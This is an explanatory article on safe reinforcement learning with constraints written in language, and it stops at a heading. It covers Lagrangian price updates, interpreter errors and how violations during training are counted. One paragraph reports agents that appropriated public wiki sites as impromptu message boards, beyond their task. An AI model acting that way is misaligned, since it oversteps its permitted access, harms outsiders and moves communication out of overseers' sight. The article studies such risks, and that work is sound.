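# Constraint violations during training and at convergence in safe reinforcement learning with rules given in language

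## Constrained reinforcement learning and rules given in words

Safe reinforcement learning trains agents to learn a task by trial and error while keeping to a rule about what they must not do. An engineer usually writes that rule as a mathematical function, but in newer work it is an ordinary sentence, such as "do not step on lava", and a learned model uses the sentence to detect when the agent has broken the rule. In either case, the agent may break the rule many times before it learns to keep it.

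In reinforcement learning without rules, an *agent*, such as a robot and the program that steers it, acts in an *environment* one step at a time. At each step, the agent receives an observation, often partial, of the environment's *state*, picks an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the function that maps observations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end point. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the expected return.

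In HazardWorld, a benchmark from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020), a robot moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 13 by 13 squares and observes only the 7 by 7 patch around it. It earns 1 point for collecting a ball, 2 for a box and 3 for a key. Some squares are lava, others water or grass. If the rule is "do not step on lava" and a strip of lava lies between the robot and the key, the reward includes no penalty for walking straight across it.

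The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every step on lava, but it is hard to choose the size of the penalty. If it is 1, the robot still gains by stepping on lava once to reach the key, which is worth 3 points. If it is 1,000, nearly any move may look bad early in training, when the robot makes many mistakes. Yang and colleagues warn that very large penalties can destabilise training and produce an agent that refuses to move. The number also means little to the person who made the rule, who cares how often the robot steps on lava and has no opinion on how many points each step should lose.

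### A limit instead of a penalty

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the two quantities apart: there is a reward to maximise, and there are one or more costs whose expected totals must stay under set limits. The standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, who had queues and networks in mind more than robots. Its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several objectives, among them short delays and high throughput. With one cost, the problem reads:

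maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where

J_R(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

J_C(π) = E[ C(s₀, a₀) + γC(s₁, a₁) + γ²C(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, R is the reward, and E is the average over the episodes that policy π would produce. C is the cost, which for the robot is 1 on each step onto lava and 0 otherwise. The limit d is the *budget*, the largest expected total cost per episode that the constraint allows. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) states the same problem with any number of costs, each with its own limit. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this is one of the most popular formulations, partly because expected cost has the same structure as expected reward. An algorithm that can estimate expected reward can therefore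 estimate expected cost too.

The constraint limits only an average. Without discounting, a budget of 1 allows a policy that steps on lava once in every episode, or one that takes ten lava steps in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Since cost is never negative, an average of zero means no violations, so only a budget of zero determines what happens in each episode. "Do not step on lava", taken literally, has a budget of zero, but experimenters usually allow more. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated driving agents under a budget of 25. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used 5 or 50, depending on the task, in a suite of first-person visual environments.

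The usual way to solve such a problem brings back the penalty, but lets the algorithm find its size. The agent maximises

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is an adjustable weight on cost. It works as a price. At λ = 2, crossing one lava square to fetch the key brings in 3 points and costs 2, so the robot crosses. At λ = 4 the same trip loses a point and the robot does better to stay off. Nobody has to guess the right price in advance, because the algorithm moves it after each batch of experience:

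new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (mean cost per episode in the batch − d))

with η a small step size. Cost above the budget pushes the price up, and cost below the budget lets it fall, though never under zero. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe λ as a "learned penalty coefficient". Since every update adds the latest excess to the old value, the price is roughly a running total of how far past policies overspent. With a budget of zero it can never come down again, because measured cost cannot fall below zero.

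*Primal-dual methods* update the policy and the multiplier in turn. A common one is PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the multiplier to proximal policy optimisation, a standard policy-training algorithm. In the driving experiments of Tetteh and Fleming, the agent gathers 20,000 steps of experience between multiplier updates, so any collisions in those steps happen before the multiplier is adjusted in response.

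### From a sentence to a predicted cost

Somebody still has to write the cost function C. For "do not step on lava" that takes a line of code, but rules quickly get harder to write. To forbid visiting the lava before visiting the water, Yang and colleagues multiply an indicator for being on lava by another for not yet having been in water, sum the product over time steps, and require the sum to equal zero. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, point out that whoever writes a cost function against harmful objects has to know every harmful object in the environment beforehand, since an object missing from the list carries no cost.

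In the language version, a person supplies a sentence x instead. Unlike an instruction, x specifies only what the agent must not do, and the agent has to learn for itself how to earn reward. The *true cost* C(s, a, x) indicates whether the agent broke the rule as its author meant it. The budget also depends on x, since some rules allow a few exceptions. A separate model, the *interpreter*, takes x and an observation (or a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions so far) and outputs a *predicted cost* Ĉ. The constrained algorithm then runs as before, with Ĉ in place of C.

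Interpreters vary considerably in how they turn words into a number. Yang and colleagues built one that encodes the sentence and the observed patch of grid as vectors, combines them, and produces a mask the size of the patch, with a 1 on every square it classifies as forbidden and a 0 elsewhere. A second network predicts the budget from the sentence alone. Yang and colleagues train both networks on examples labelled using the true cost, then withhold the true cost while the policy learns from the mask.

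Lou and colleagues predict costs without the labels. One pretrained language model condenses the rule to its core. Templates turn the observation into a short description, and a second language model converts both texts into vectors. The predicted cost is 1 if the similarity between the vectors exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise. The method assumes that the description will resemble the rule when the robot is doing what the rule forbids.

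A more recent variant omits the comparison. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model is given a written description of the cost and writes a short program that returns 0 for a safe observation and 1 for an unsafe one. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) sets up the same mapping from rule to cost function for agents that produce text instead of moving through a grid or along a road, with "Do not reveal private data" as an example rule.

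All of these can be wrong in two ways. In a *missed violation*, the robot steps on lava but the interpreter assigns no cost (C = 1, Ĉ = 0). In a *false alarm*, the interpreter marks a permitted action or state as a violation, such as a step into harmless water (C = 0, Ĉ = 1). In Lou and colleagues' design, raising the threshold T lets more violations through, while lowering it causes more false alarms. The program-writing prompt in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* specifies a function that is "a little more conservative" and may count near-violations as unsafe, a deliberate choice to accept some false alarms in exchange for fewer missed violations.

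When both costs are either 0 or 1, the gap between them is simple bookkeeping:

J_C(π) = J_Ĉ(π) + expected missed violations − expected false alarms

with all four terms summed over an episode and discounted alike. Training controls only J_Ĉ, the expected total of the predicted cost. If the interpreter overlooks two lava steps per episode and raises no false alarms, a policy that is exactly on budget by predicted cost is two steps over by the true one. And an interpreter that overlooks one lava step and flags one harmless step arrives at precisely the right total, so a correct sum is no proof that it can recognise lava.

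Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, examined a safety score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a caption. Without training the model further, they gave it eight captions about safe and dangerous driving and scored frames from a simulated race car whose policy never received the score. Over 130 collisions, the score dropped for about twenty steps before contact, but the drop was 1.37 standard deviations when the hazards were far away and only 0.34, with an interval that includes zero, when they were near. Negating the captions about safe driving had almost no effect. They conclude that the score mostly tracked how closely the picture resembled a race car on a track, the scene that all the captions share. CLIP had no training on the rule in question, so the result does not carry over directly to an interpreter like that of Yang and colleagues, which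 learns from labelled violations. It is still a good reason to treat C and Ĉ as separate quantities even when they seem to move together.

### Three kinds of rule

"Do not step on lava" is among the easiest rules to check, because a single observation shows whether the robot has broken it. HazardWorld sorts its rules into three kinds that are harder to check.

*Budgetary* rules limit how often something may happen. In one example, the robot has special shoes and may walk on lava up to five times. The interpreter has to recognise lava and extract the number 5 from the sentence. A person who says "up to five times" presumably means five times per episode, but a budget of 5 in the constrained problem caps the average, so an episode with ten steps on lava is allowed if another has none. For a rule against touching lava more than three times, *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues,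 2024) instead assigns a violation and its cost only to the touch that exceeds the limit. Average cost then measures how often the robot breaks the rule, which is closer to what the speaker meant.

*Relational* rules set a minimum distance, as in "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them." Many of the squares this rule forbids are plain ground near water. An interpreter that only finds the object named in the sentence will miss every violation that occurs near the object but not on it.

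*Sequential* rules are bans that take effect after an earlier event, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." Whether stepping into water violates this rule depends on where the robot has already been. The formula for J_C assumes that cost is a function of the current state and action, which is true here only if the state records whether the robot has touched grass. Yang and colleagues give their interpreter a memory of past states to handle these rules. Dong and colleagues, whose own example is a ban on driving after drinking wine, use an interpreter that evaluates the whole trajectory. They also spread some of the cost over earlier steps, because otherwise the agent gets no signal when it walks onto the grass and the ban begins.

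Suppose that training succeeds, and after many thousands of episodes the robot walks around the lava to the key every time. In a simulation, the earlier burns do not matter. On a real robot they can, and Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a product, where a bad move in the first hour can wreck the arm or hurt someone nearby. Stooke and colleagues therefore require an agent to avoid hazards throughout learning and not only at *convergence*, the stage at which further training no longer changes the policy appreciably. When the rule is given in language, the agent is trained on the interpreter's cost signal, but the true cost reflects the actual harm. Even if the final agent obeys the rule, we therefore still need to know how often it broke the rule during training, and whether those violations were counted by the true cost or by the interpreter's.

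## Ways of counting violations during training

Suppose the budget is 1 and the robot trains for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each. In odd-numbered episodes it stays off the lava, and in even-numbered episodes it steps on lava twice, so the cost per episode alternates between 0 and 2. An observer would count 1,000 breaches of the rule, but the total violation is 0 by one standard measure and 500 by another.

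Many benchmarks compare algorithms only by the return and cost of the final policy, as Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) point out in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. In the example, that cost is 2 if training stops after episode 1,000, but 0 if it stops one episode earlier. Some theoretical guarantees avoid this problem by covering only an average of all the policies from training. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that people deploy a single policy, so the guarantee should hold for that one.

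### Weak and strong violation

Let π₁, π₂, …, π_K be the policies that the agent follows in its K training episodes. The two usual totals are

weak cumulative violation = Σₖ (J_C(πₖ) − d)

strong cumulative violation = Σₖ max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d)

In the example, the weak sum adds −1 for each of the 500 safe episodes and +1 for each of the 500 unsafe ones, so the total is 0. The strong sum replaces each −1 with 0, which gives a total of 500.

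*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of alternation to show that an algorithm with no weak violation may be unsafe in every second episode. The paper argues that if a car hits a wall in one episode, driving too cautiously in the next does not make up for it. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches can do irreversible harm.

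If weak violation is zero, a policy drawn at random from the whole of training has an expected cost equal to the budget, but the measure doesn't show how the cost was spread over the episodes. Strong violation is more informative, but it isn't a count of breaches either, because it leaves out any cost the budget permits. The table compares three possible training runs, each with 1,000 episodes of 100 steps and a total of 1,000 steps on lava.

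| | One lava step in every episode | 0 and 2 lava steps in alternate episodes | 100 lava steps in each of the first ten episodes, then none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final policy | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak violation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong violation | 0 | 500 | 990 |
| Steps on lava | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lava steps ÷ all training steps | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Longest unbroken stretch on lava ÷ episode length | 0.01 | 0.02 (if the two steps are consecutive) | 1.00 |

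The robot in the first column stays within its budget, so it may keep stepping on lava once per episode even after convergence. If its owner meant that it should never step on lava, a measure that subtracts the budget cannot show the mistake. The robot that spends ten whole episodes on lava has the best final policy, even though its strong violation is the worst.

Both formulas use the expected cost of each policy, J_C(πₖ), rather than the cost the robot actually incurred. The example assumes that the two are equal. If a robot instead kept a single policy that led to 0 or 2 lava steps with equal probability, its log would look much like the alternating one, only less regular. But its expected cost would be 1 in every episode, so its strong violation would be 0. Computing the excess from the logged costs would give about 500. A strong violation in a theorem may therefore be a different quantity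 from one in a plot.

Theoretical work from 2026 uses both totals. The formula in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) resembles strong violation because it contains the same max(0, ·), but it takes the maximum after summing over episodes, so safe episodes still offset unsafe ones and the alternating robot still scores 0. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) first bounds the total that allows cancellation, then changes the algorithm to bound "hard" violation, which doesn't allow cancellation. The modified version accumulates only the positive estimated violations in the update that plays the multiplier's role.

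These bounds describe how fast the total can grow with the number of episodes, K. If strong violation grows like √K, a thousand times as many episodes lead to only about 32 times as much violation, and the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. Zuo, Wang and He list two algorithms from 2025 with this rate, but neither has a guarantee that the last policy converges. Müller and colleagues' algorithm has that guarantee, but its bound grows like K^0.93. With a thousand times as many episodes, the bound is about 617 times as large, which is not far from the 1,000-fold increase in violation for an agent that never improves.

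Zuo, Wang and He's algorithm, FlexDOME, keeps strong violation nearly constant as the number of episodes grows, and its last policy also converges. It aims below the budget at first and reduces this safety margin as evidence accumulates. The constant still depends on the number of states and actions and on the length of an episode, and could be large.

### Cost rate

Experimenters had no agreed way to measure safety during training when OpenAI released Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks, in 2019. In the accompanying paper, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier work in which some researchers compared learning curves by eye and others counted how often the agent entered a bad state. They proposed a single number:

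cost rate = total cost over all of training ÷ total number of training steps

In Safety Gym, a robot moves to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards, and each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the episode's cost. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the experiments used a budget of 25 per episode, so a run that averages 25 has a cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025. The two simpler robots trained for ten million steps, so a run at that rate throughout training would include 250,000 unsafe steps.

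Ray and colleagues count all cost, including the part that the budget allows, because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. They divide by the number of steps to compare runs of different lengths. They concede that a much longer run can average away a bad start. For example, if an agent takes 5,000 unsafe steps in its first 100,000 and none after that, its cost rate falls from 0.05 at 100,000 steps to 0.0005 at ten million, although the damage remains. They also concede that a run whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one, as the table above shows.

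Their results, averaged over 18 environments, take an agent trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with no constraint as the reference, with a score of 1 on everything:

| | Return | Final policy's excess over the budget | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

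TRPO-Lagrangian adds the multiplier to trust region policy optimisation, another standard algorithm. Both Lagrangian methods ended close to the budget, but their cost rate over all of training was about a quarter of the unconstrained agent's. These results differ partly because the cost rate includes the permitted cost, which the excess leaves out. An agent that was on budget from its first step would score 0 for excess and well above 0 for cost rate. The Lagrangian methods also gave up most of the return. Constrained Policy Optimization, which tries to enforce the constraint at every update, kept more of the return but failed to satisfy the constraint in nearly all environments.

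### Single steps and unbroken stretches

A total per episode can also hide what happens within the episode. Take a robot arm whose cost at each step is the force it applies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that anything above 0.5 is dangerous. Over 100 steps, an arm that alternates between 0 and 1 has a total cost of 50, the same as an arm that stays at 0.5. With a budget of 50 per episode, neither has any strong violation. *Step-wise violation* applies a limit τ at every step instead:

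step-wise violation = Σₖ Σₜ max(0, C(sₜ, aₜ) − τ)

where the inner sum runs over the steps of episode k. The steady arm scores 0. The alternating arm exceeds the limit by 0.5 on 50 steps and scores 25 per episode, because a gentle step cannot offset a forceful one. On lava, where the cost is 0 or 1, setting τ to 0 turns step-wise violation into the plain number of breaches, which was 1,000 in the opening example.

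In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) study an algorithm that may violate the limit while it explores, and prove that its total step-wise violation over K episodes grows no faster than about √K. If every cost above the limit exceeds it by at least some fixed amount, the total hardly grows with further episodes. They define an action as safe only if it respects the limit and cannot lead to a state with no safe way to continue. Stepping onto a slide that ends in lava is therefore unsafe, but the violation total includes only the later step in which the robot reaches the lava.

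None of these totals depends on whether the unsafe steps are consecutive. Eckel and colleagues argue that one long violation is more harmful than a few brief ones, and that the agent learns more from brief violations about where the danger begins. For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They take the largest of these values in each batch of experience, then average the highest batch values for each third of training. They call the result *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*.

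They tried it on Circle2D, a small task in which an agent earns more the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden disc. Episodes last at most 50 steps and the budget is 5. Three of their five algorithms illustrate how the measures can disagree on the hardest version of the task:

| | Cost rate | Consecutive-cost score, last third of training | Cost of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.11 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
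| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.19 | 9.00 |

WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of the average over all outcomes. It had the same cost rate as Constrained Policy Optimization, but late in training its worst stretches of unsafe steps lasted about half an episode, compared with a fifth for Constrained Policy Optimization. WCSAC's final policy incurred almost no cost, while that of Constrained Policy Optimization was over budget. WCSAC is therefore the better choice if only the finished policy matters, but it might not be if accidents during training matter too. The exact figures call for some caution because they come from only three random seeds. The direction of the gap in worst stretches is more convincing. Constrained Policy Optimization collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one, which would tend to make the worst stretch longer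 for Constrained Policy Optimization, yet it was shorter.

TRPO-Lagrangian has the lowest consecutive-cost score of the three only because it ignored the constraint and went straight through the forbidden disc, which takes little time. Eckel and colleagues recommend checking the score against the curve of expected cost, which in this case stays above the budget. Whether one long violation is worse than several short ones depends on the hazard. A motor may survive brief overheating many times, but if lava destroys the robot on contact, the length of the violation makes no difference.

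### "Zero violation" may begin at convergence

A promise of zero violation may cover only the policy after convergence, as it does in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021). When penalties arrive only after an accident, an agent that has stopped having accidents also stops receiving any signal about danger. To address this, the paper's method, *safe set actor-critic*, uses a danger score that rises as the agent gets closer to an obstacle or approaches it faster. The agent learns how each action changes the score, so it can recognise a dangerous action before taking it.

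Ma and colleagues' converged policy had no violations in four Safety Gym environments, while PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization continued to have a few, even with a budget of zero. Ma and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee zero violations during training, and their agents had some in the early stages. Their cost rate curves fall towards zero, as they would for any agent that eventually stopped violating the constraint, no matter how many violations it had before that.

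### When violations in training do harm

Those early violations hurt nobody, because Ma and colleagues trained entirely in simulation. In a second experiment, on driving through an intersection, they transferred the finished policy to a real autonomous-vehicle controller, but the traffic was still simulated and the controller did no learning. For a project like this, the final policy's constraint cost matters most, and violations in training mainly waste computing time.

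Ray and colleagues agree that accidents in a simulator are usually no cause for concern, but they worry about training in the real world. They argue, without measurements, that this can be expected for tasks that involve people or very complex systems, since these are hard to simulate well. On hardware, a breach does the same damage whether or not the budget allowed for it, so the number of unsafe steps indicates the harm better than the excess over the budget. Where stress builds up over time, as in the power grids that Zuo, Wang and He mention, the size and duration of each excess also matter.

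For language models that operate software, the harm from a violation depends on what the tools are connected to. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's ROME model, describes a training system that runs the model's actions in isolated sandboxes. As long as the isolation holds, a model that deletes the wrong files has destroyed only a copy. An email or an edit to a public website reaches other people, and restarting the episode does not undo it. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had appropriated wiki sites as impromptu message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The incident illustrates what agents with access to live websites can do to outsiders, but it does not show how often reinforcement learning leads to such behaviour.

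A cost function that covered only the agents' own task would have assigned the incident a cost of zero, and none of the measures above would have counted it. The same can happen when the rule is given in words. If the interpreter fails to detect one of the two lava steps in each unsafe episode of the opening example, the predicted cost alternates between 0 and 1. Strong violation calculated from this predicted cost drops from 500 to 0, even though the robot still steps on lava 1,000 times.

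## Why the usual guarantee covers only the final or average policy

Theorems about primal-dual methods usually concern the *average policy*, which is a policy drawn at random from all those produced during training. They show that its expected reward and cost approach those of the best policy within the cost limit. They guarantee very little about the individual policies the robot follows while it learns, because of how the method adjusts its penalty on cost.

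### The two updates

After each episode or batch of experience, a primal-dual method changes the policy and then the multiplier. In the version that Müller and colleagues analysed in 2024, rewritten here in terms of costs, the policy update is

new π(a | s) ∝ old π(a | s) × exp(η × Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the expected total of R − λC if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the old policy afterwards. The step size is η, and the sign ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Actions that earn more reward, net of the price of their cost, become more likely, but only gradually. The multiplier update is

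new λ = min(λ_max, max(0, old λ + η × (J_C(π) − d)))

which is the familiar rule for the price with a ceiling λ_max on top.

*Dual methods* update the penalty weight by the same rule, but they compute the best policy for each weight rather than changing the policy gradually. Müller and colleagues found persistent swings in both kinds of method. The dual kind is easier to work through by hand.

### An example with two routes

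Suppose the robot can reach the key by a shortcut over lava, with reward 10 and cost 4, or by a detour, with reward 6 and cost 0. The cost budget is 1. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the shortcut is worth 10 − 4λ and the detour 6, so the shortcut is better when λ is below 1. The robot takes the better route at the current penalty, and the detour if they tie. The penalty starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1, so each shortcut raises it by 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3 and each detour lowers it by 0.1.

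| Episode | Price before | Route | Cost minus budget | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | shortcut | +3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | shortcut | +3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | shortcut | +3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | shortcut | +3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | detour | −1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.1 | detour | −1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | detour | −1 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.9 | shortcut | +3 | 1.2 |

The price after episode 8 is the same as after episode 4, so the robot keeps repeating three detours and one shortcut. Over 1,000 episodes, it takes the shortcut 253 times and the detour 747 times, for an average cost of 1.012 and an average reward of 7.012. Both averages are only 0.012 above those of the best policy within the budget, which takes the shortcut with probability 1/4 and has an average cost of 1 and an average reward of 7.

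In weak violation the detours offset the shortcuts, so the total is 253 × 3 − 747 = 12. Strong violation counts only the excesses, so it is 253 × 3 = 759. After a million episodes, weak violation would still be 12, while strong violation would have grown to about 750,000.

None of the 1,000 policies is the right one, because each always takes the same route. If the robot's owner draws one of them at random and keeps it, there is about a one in four chance that the robot will cross the lava on every run from then on. The expected cost of 1.012 is an average over that draw. To get a long-run cost near the budget, the owner would have to draw again before every episode.

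Changing the step size doesn't help much:

| Step size | Shortcuts before the first detour | Weak violation after 1,000 episodes | Strong violation after 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34 | 100 | 825 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 12 | 759 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 750 |

A larger step shortens the initial run of shortcuts because the penalty reaches 1 sooner. After that, the robot still takes the shortcut in one out of four episodes.

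### Why the average converges

The price itself keeps the accounts. Ignoring the ceiling, each update adds η times the latest excess to λ, or slightly more if the rule has to stop λ from falling below zero. Adding up all K updates from a starting price of 0 gives

weak violation ≤ final λ / η

In the example, λ never reaches zero after the start, so the two sides are equal, at 1.2 / 0.1 = 12. As long as λ stays bounded, the average excess per episode is at most λ / (ηK), which shrinks towards zero as K grows.

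The average reward comes out right for a related reason. Write xₖ for the excess J_C(πₖ) − d in episode k. Because the robot chooses the best policy at price λₖ, its reward minus λₖxₖ is at least as high as the reward of the best policy within the budget. Summing this over all episodes and using the price rule to bound the sum of λₖxₖ gives

average reward ≥ best reward within the budget − (η/2) × average of xₖ²

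In the example, the last term is about 0.15. A smaller η tightens this bound on reward but loosens the bound on violation, which has η in its denominator. Setting η proportional to 1/√K balances the two bounds, and weak violation then grows no faster than about √K.

The argument needs something to stop the price from rising forever. In the example, the detour does this because its cost is below the budget, so the price falls whenever the robot takes it. The theorems assume that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget, and the size of that gap, the *slack*, appears in their bounds. According to Müller and colleagues, all the primal-dual analyses they know of depend on this slack. But cost can't be negative, so no policy has slack when the budget is zero. These theorems, even in their weak form, therefore don't cover the literal reading of "do not step on lava".

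### Why single policies keep swinging

In the example, the basic method's strong violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so no better proof could turn the bound on its weak violation into one on strong violation. Müller and colleagues call the offsetting *error cancellation* and trace it to the optimisation method, which converges on average but not in its latest policy.

The penalty can't keep the robot at the right mixture of routes, which is one shortcut in every four trips. The shortcut is strictly better when the penalty is below 1, and the detour is strictly better when it is above 1. At exactly 1 the two routes are equally good, so the robot has no reason to choose that mixture over any other.

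The gradual policy update of a primal-dual method smooths the switch between routes but introduces a lag. Suppose the robot has been over budget for some time and its cost has just come down to the budget of 1. The Lagrange multiplier is still above 1 because it includes the sum of the earlier excesses, so the shortcut keeps getting less likely. Cost then falls below the budget and the multiplier begins to drop, but by the time the shortcut starts to become more likely, the robot has been cautious for a while. The low cost during this phase pushes the multiplier too low. Stooke and colleagues had seen such oscillations in deep reinforcement learning and reduced them with a controller from engineering, which worked in experiments but had no guarantee.

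In 2020 Yonathan Efroni, Shie Mannor and Matteo Pirotta left open whether methods with a multiplier could keep strong violation growing more slowly than the number of episodes, K. Methods based on linear programming already could, with growth of about √K, but they need a lot of computation when there are many states and actions. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues gave the first partial answer in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Their dual algorithm also achieves growth of about √K, but it has to solve a harder optimisation problem in each episode and must be given a policy known to be safe, along with that policy's slack.

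### Damping the swings

The 2024 algorithm does without a known safe policy. Müller and colleagues add two terms to the objective, both scaled by a small number τ. One rewards the policy for *entropy*, meaning for spreading its probability over several actions. The other penalises large values of the multiplier. The multiplier update becomes

new λ = min(λ_max, max(0, (1 − ητ) × old λ + η × (J_C(π) − d)))

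so the price loses a small fraction of its past at every step. The entropy term has a similar effect on the policy, whose old preferences also fade a little with each update. This acts like friction on a pendulum. The modified problem has a single solution, and the proof shows that the distance to it shrinks by the factor 1 − ητ per update, apart from a remainder that small steps keep under control.

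However, the modified problem has a slightly different solution from the original. On the two routes with τ = 0.1 and a small enough step size, the damped updates settle on a mixture with an expected cost of about 1.10. The swings stop, but the robot is now over budget by about 0.1 in every episode, so strong violation still grows without limit. To remove this excess, τ has to shrink, which weakens the damping and requires even smaller steps.

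That trade-off explains why the guaranteed convergence is so slow. When the costs and the workings of the environment are known exactly, the theorem guarantees that the latest policy is within a chosen error after a number of updates that grows as the tenth power of 1/error, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many updates. When the agent also has to learn the environment, the result is the K^0.93 bound on strong violation. This bound still implies that the share of episodes over budget by more than any fixed amount goes to zero, which no earlier primal-dual method could guarantee.

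Müller and colleagues tested the algorithm on small random problems with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode. They made the constraint conflict with the reward, because otherwise a high-reward policy would often satisfy the constraint by accident and no swings would appear. The standard primal-dual algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout the run. A larger step size made it oscillate faster but did not change the size of the swings. With damping, the swings died down and the policy converged. The standard algorithm scored better on weak violation, so a comparison on that measure alone would have favoured the less safe method.

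Each curve is an average of five runs. The damped algorithm used settings chosen by experiment, because with the theorem's settings many episodes pass before any benefit appears. The simulation is good evidence that cancellation happens in practice and that damping can stop it, but it doesn't test the K^0.93 bound, which looks pessimistic compared with the results.

### Optimism about unknown costs

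The robot in the two-route example reacts to true costs, but a real agent has to estimate them from experience. These algorithms estimate them low. The 2023 algorithm takes the average cost measured for an action and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty. The allowance shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried the action, so halving it takes about four times as many tries. The 2024 algorithm does the equivalent.

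Optimism is a standard way to explore, because an agent that assumed the worst about every untried action might never find out that a path is harmless. But optimism about costs makes unfamiliar lava look safer than it is, so the robot may enter it partly because it knows so little about it. The violation bounds include the resulting breaches. They limit how fast the total grows, which is possible because the agent learns from its violations.

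### Nearly constant strong violation

FlexDOME, the 2026 algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, combines the same kind of damping with its shrinking safety margin below the budget. For each episode t after an initial phase, they prove a bound of the form

violation in episode t ≤ max(0, learning error + damping error − margin)

Earlier methods with margins let the total margin offset the total error, which controls only weak violation. Zuo and colleagues instead make the margin shrink no faster than each source of error. Both the margin and the strength of the damping fall roughly as t^(−1/6). Once the margin exceeds the errors, the bound on violation is zero in every later episode, so total violation stops growing. This caution reduces reward, and the cumulative shortfall from the best permitted policy can grow as K^(5/6).

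"Nearly constant" describes how the bound grows with the number of episodes. The notation omits factors that depend on the logarithm of that number, and the constant includes all violations from the initial phase. The proof assumes the worst case for that phase, a violation equal to the full length of the episode every time. The phase ends when the margin has shrunk to half the slack, because before then no policy is guaranteed to meet the tightened constraint.

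The experiments used 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps per episode and one constraint. For a problem of that size, the prescribed margin starts above 10,000, although the total it applies to can never exceed 5. By the formula in the paper's appendix, the initial phase lasts more than 10^21 episodes, even with the largest slack such a problem could have. The theorem therefore permits a violation in every episode of any training run that could take place.

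In the experiments, again averaged over five runs, FlexDOME still kept violation near zero while two competing methods oscillated, and removing the damping brought the oscillations back. But Zuo and colleagues had multiplied the margin by 10^(−5) to make it less conservative, which left it too small to cover the errors in the way the proof requires. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the version they tested.

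### A price that starts at zero

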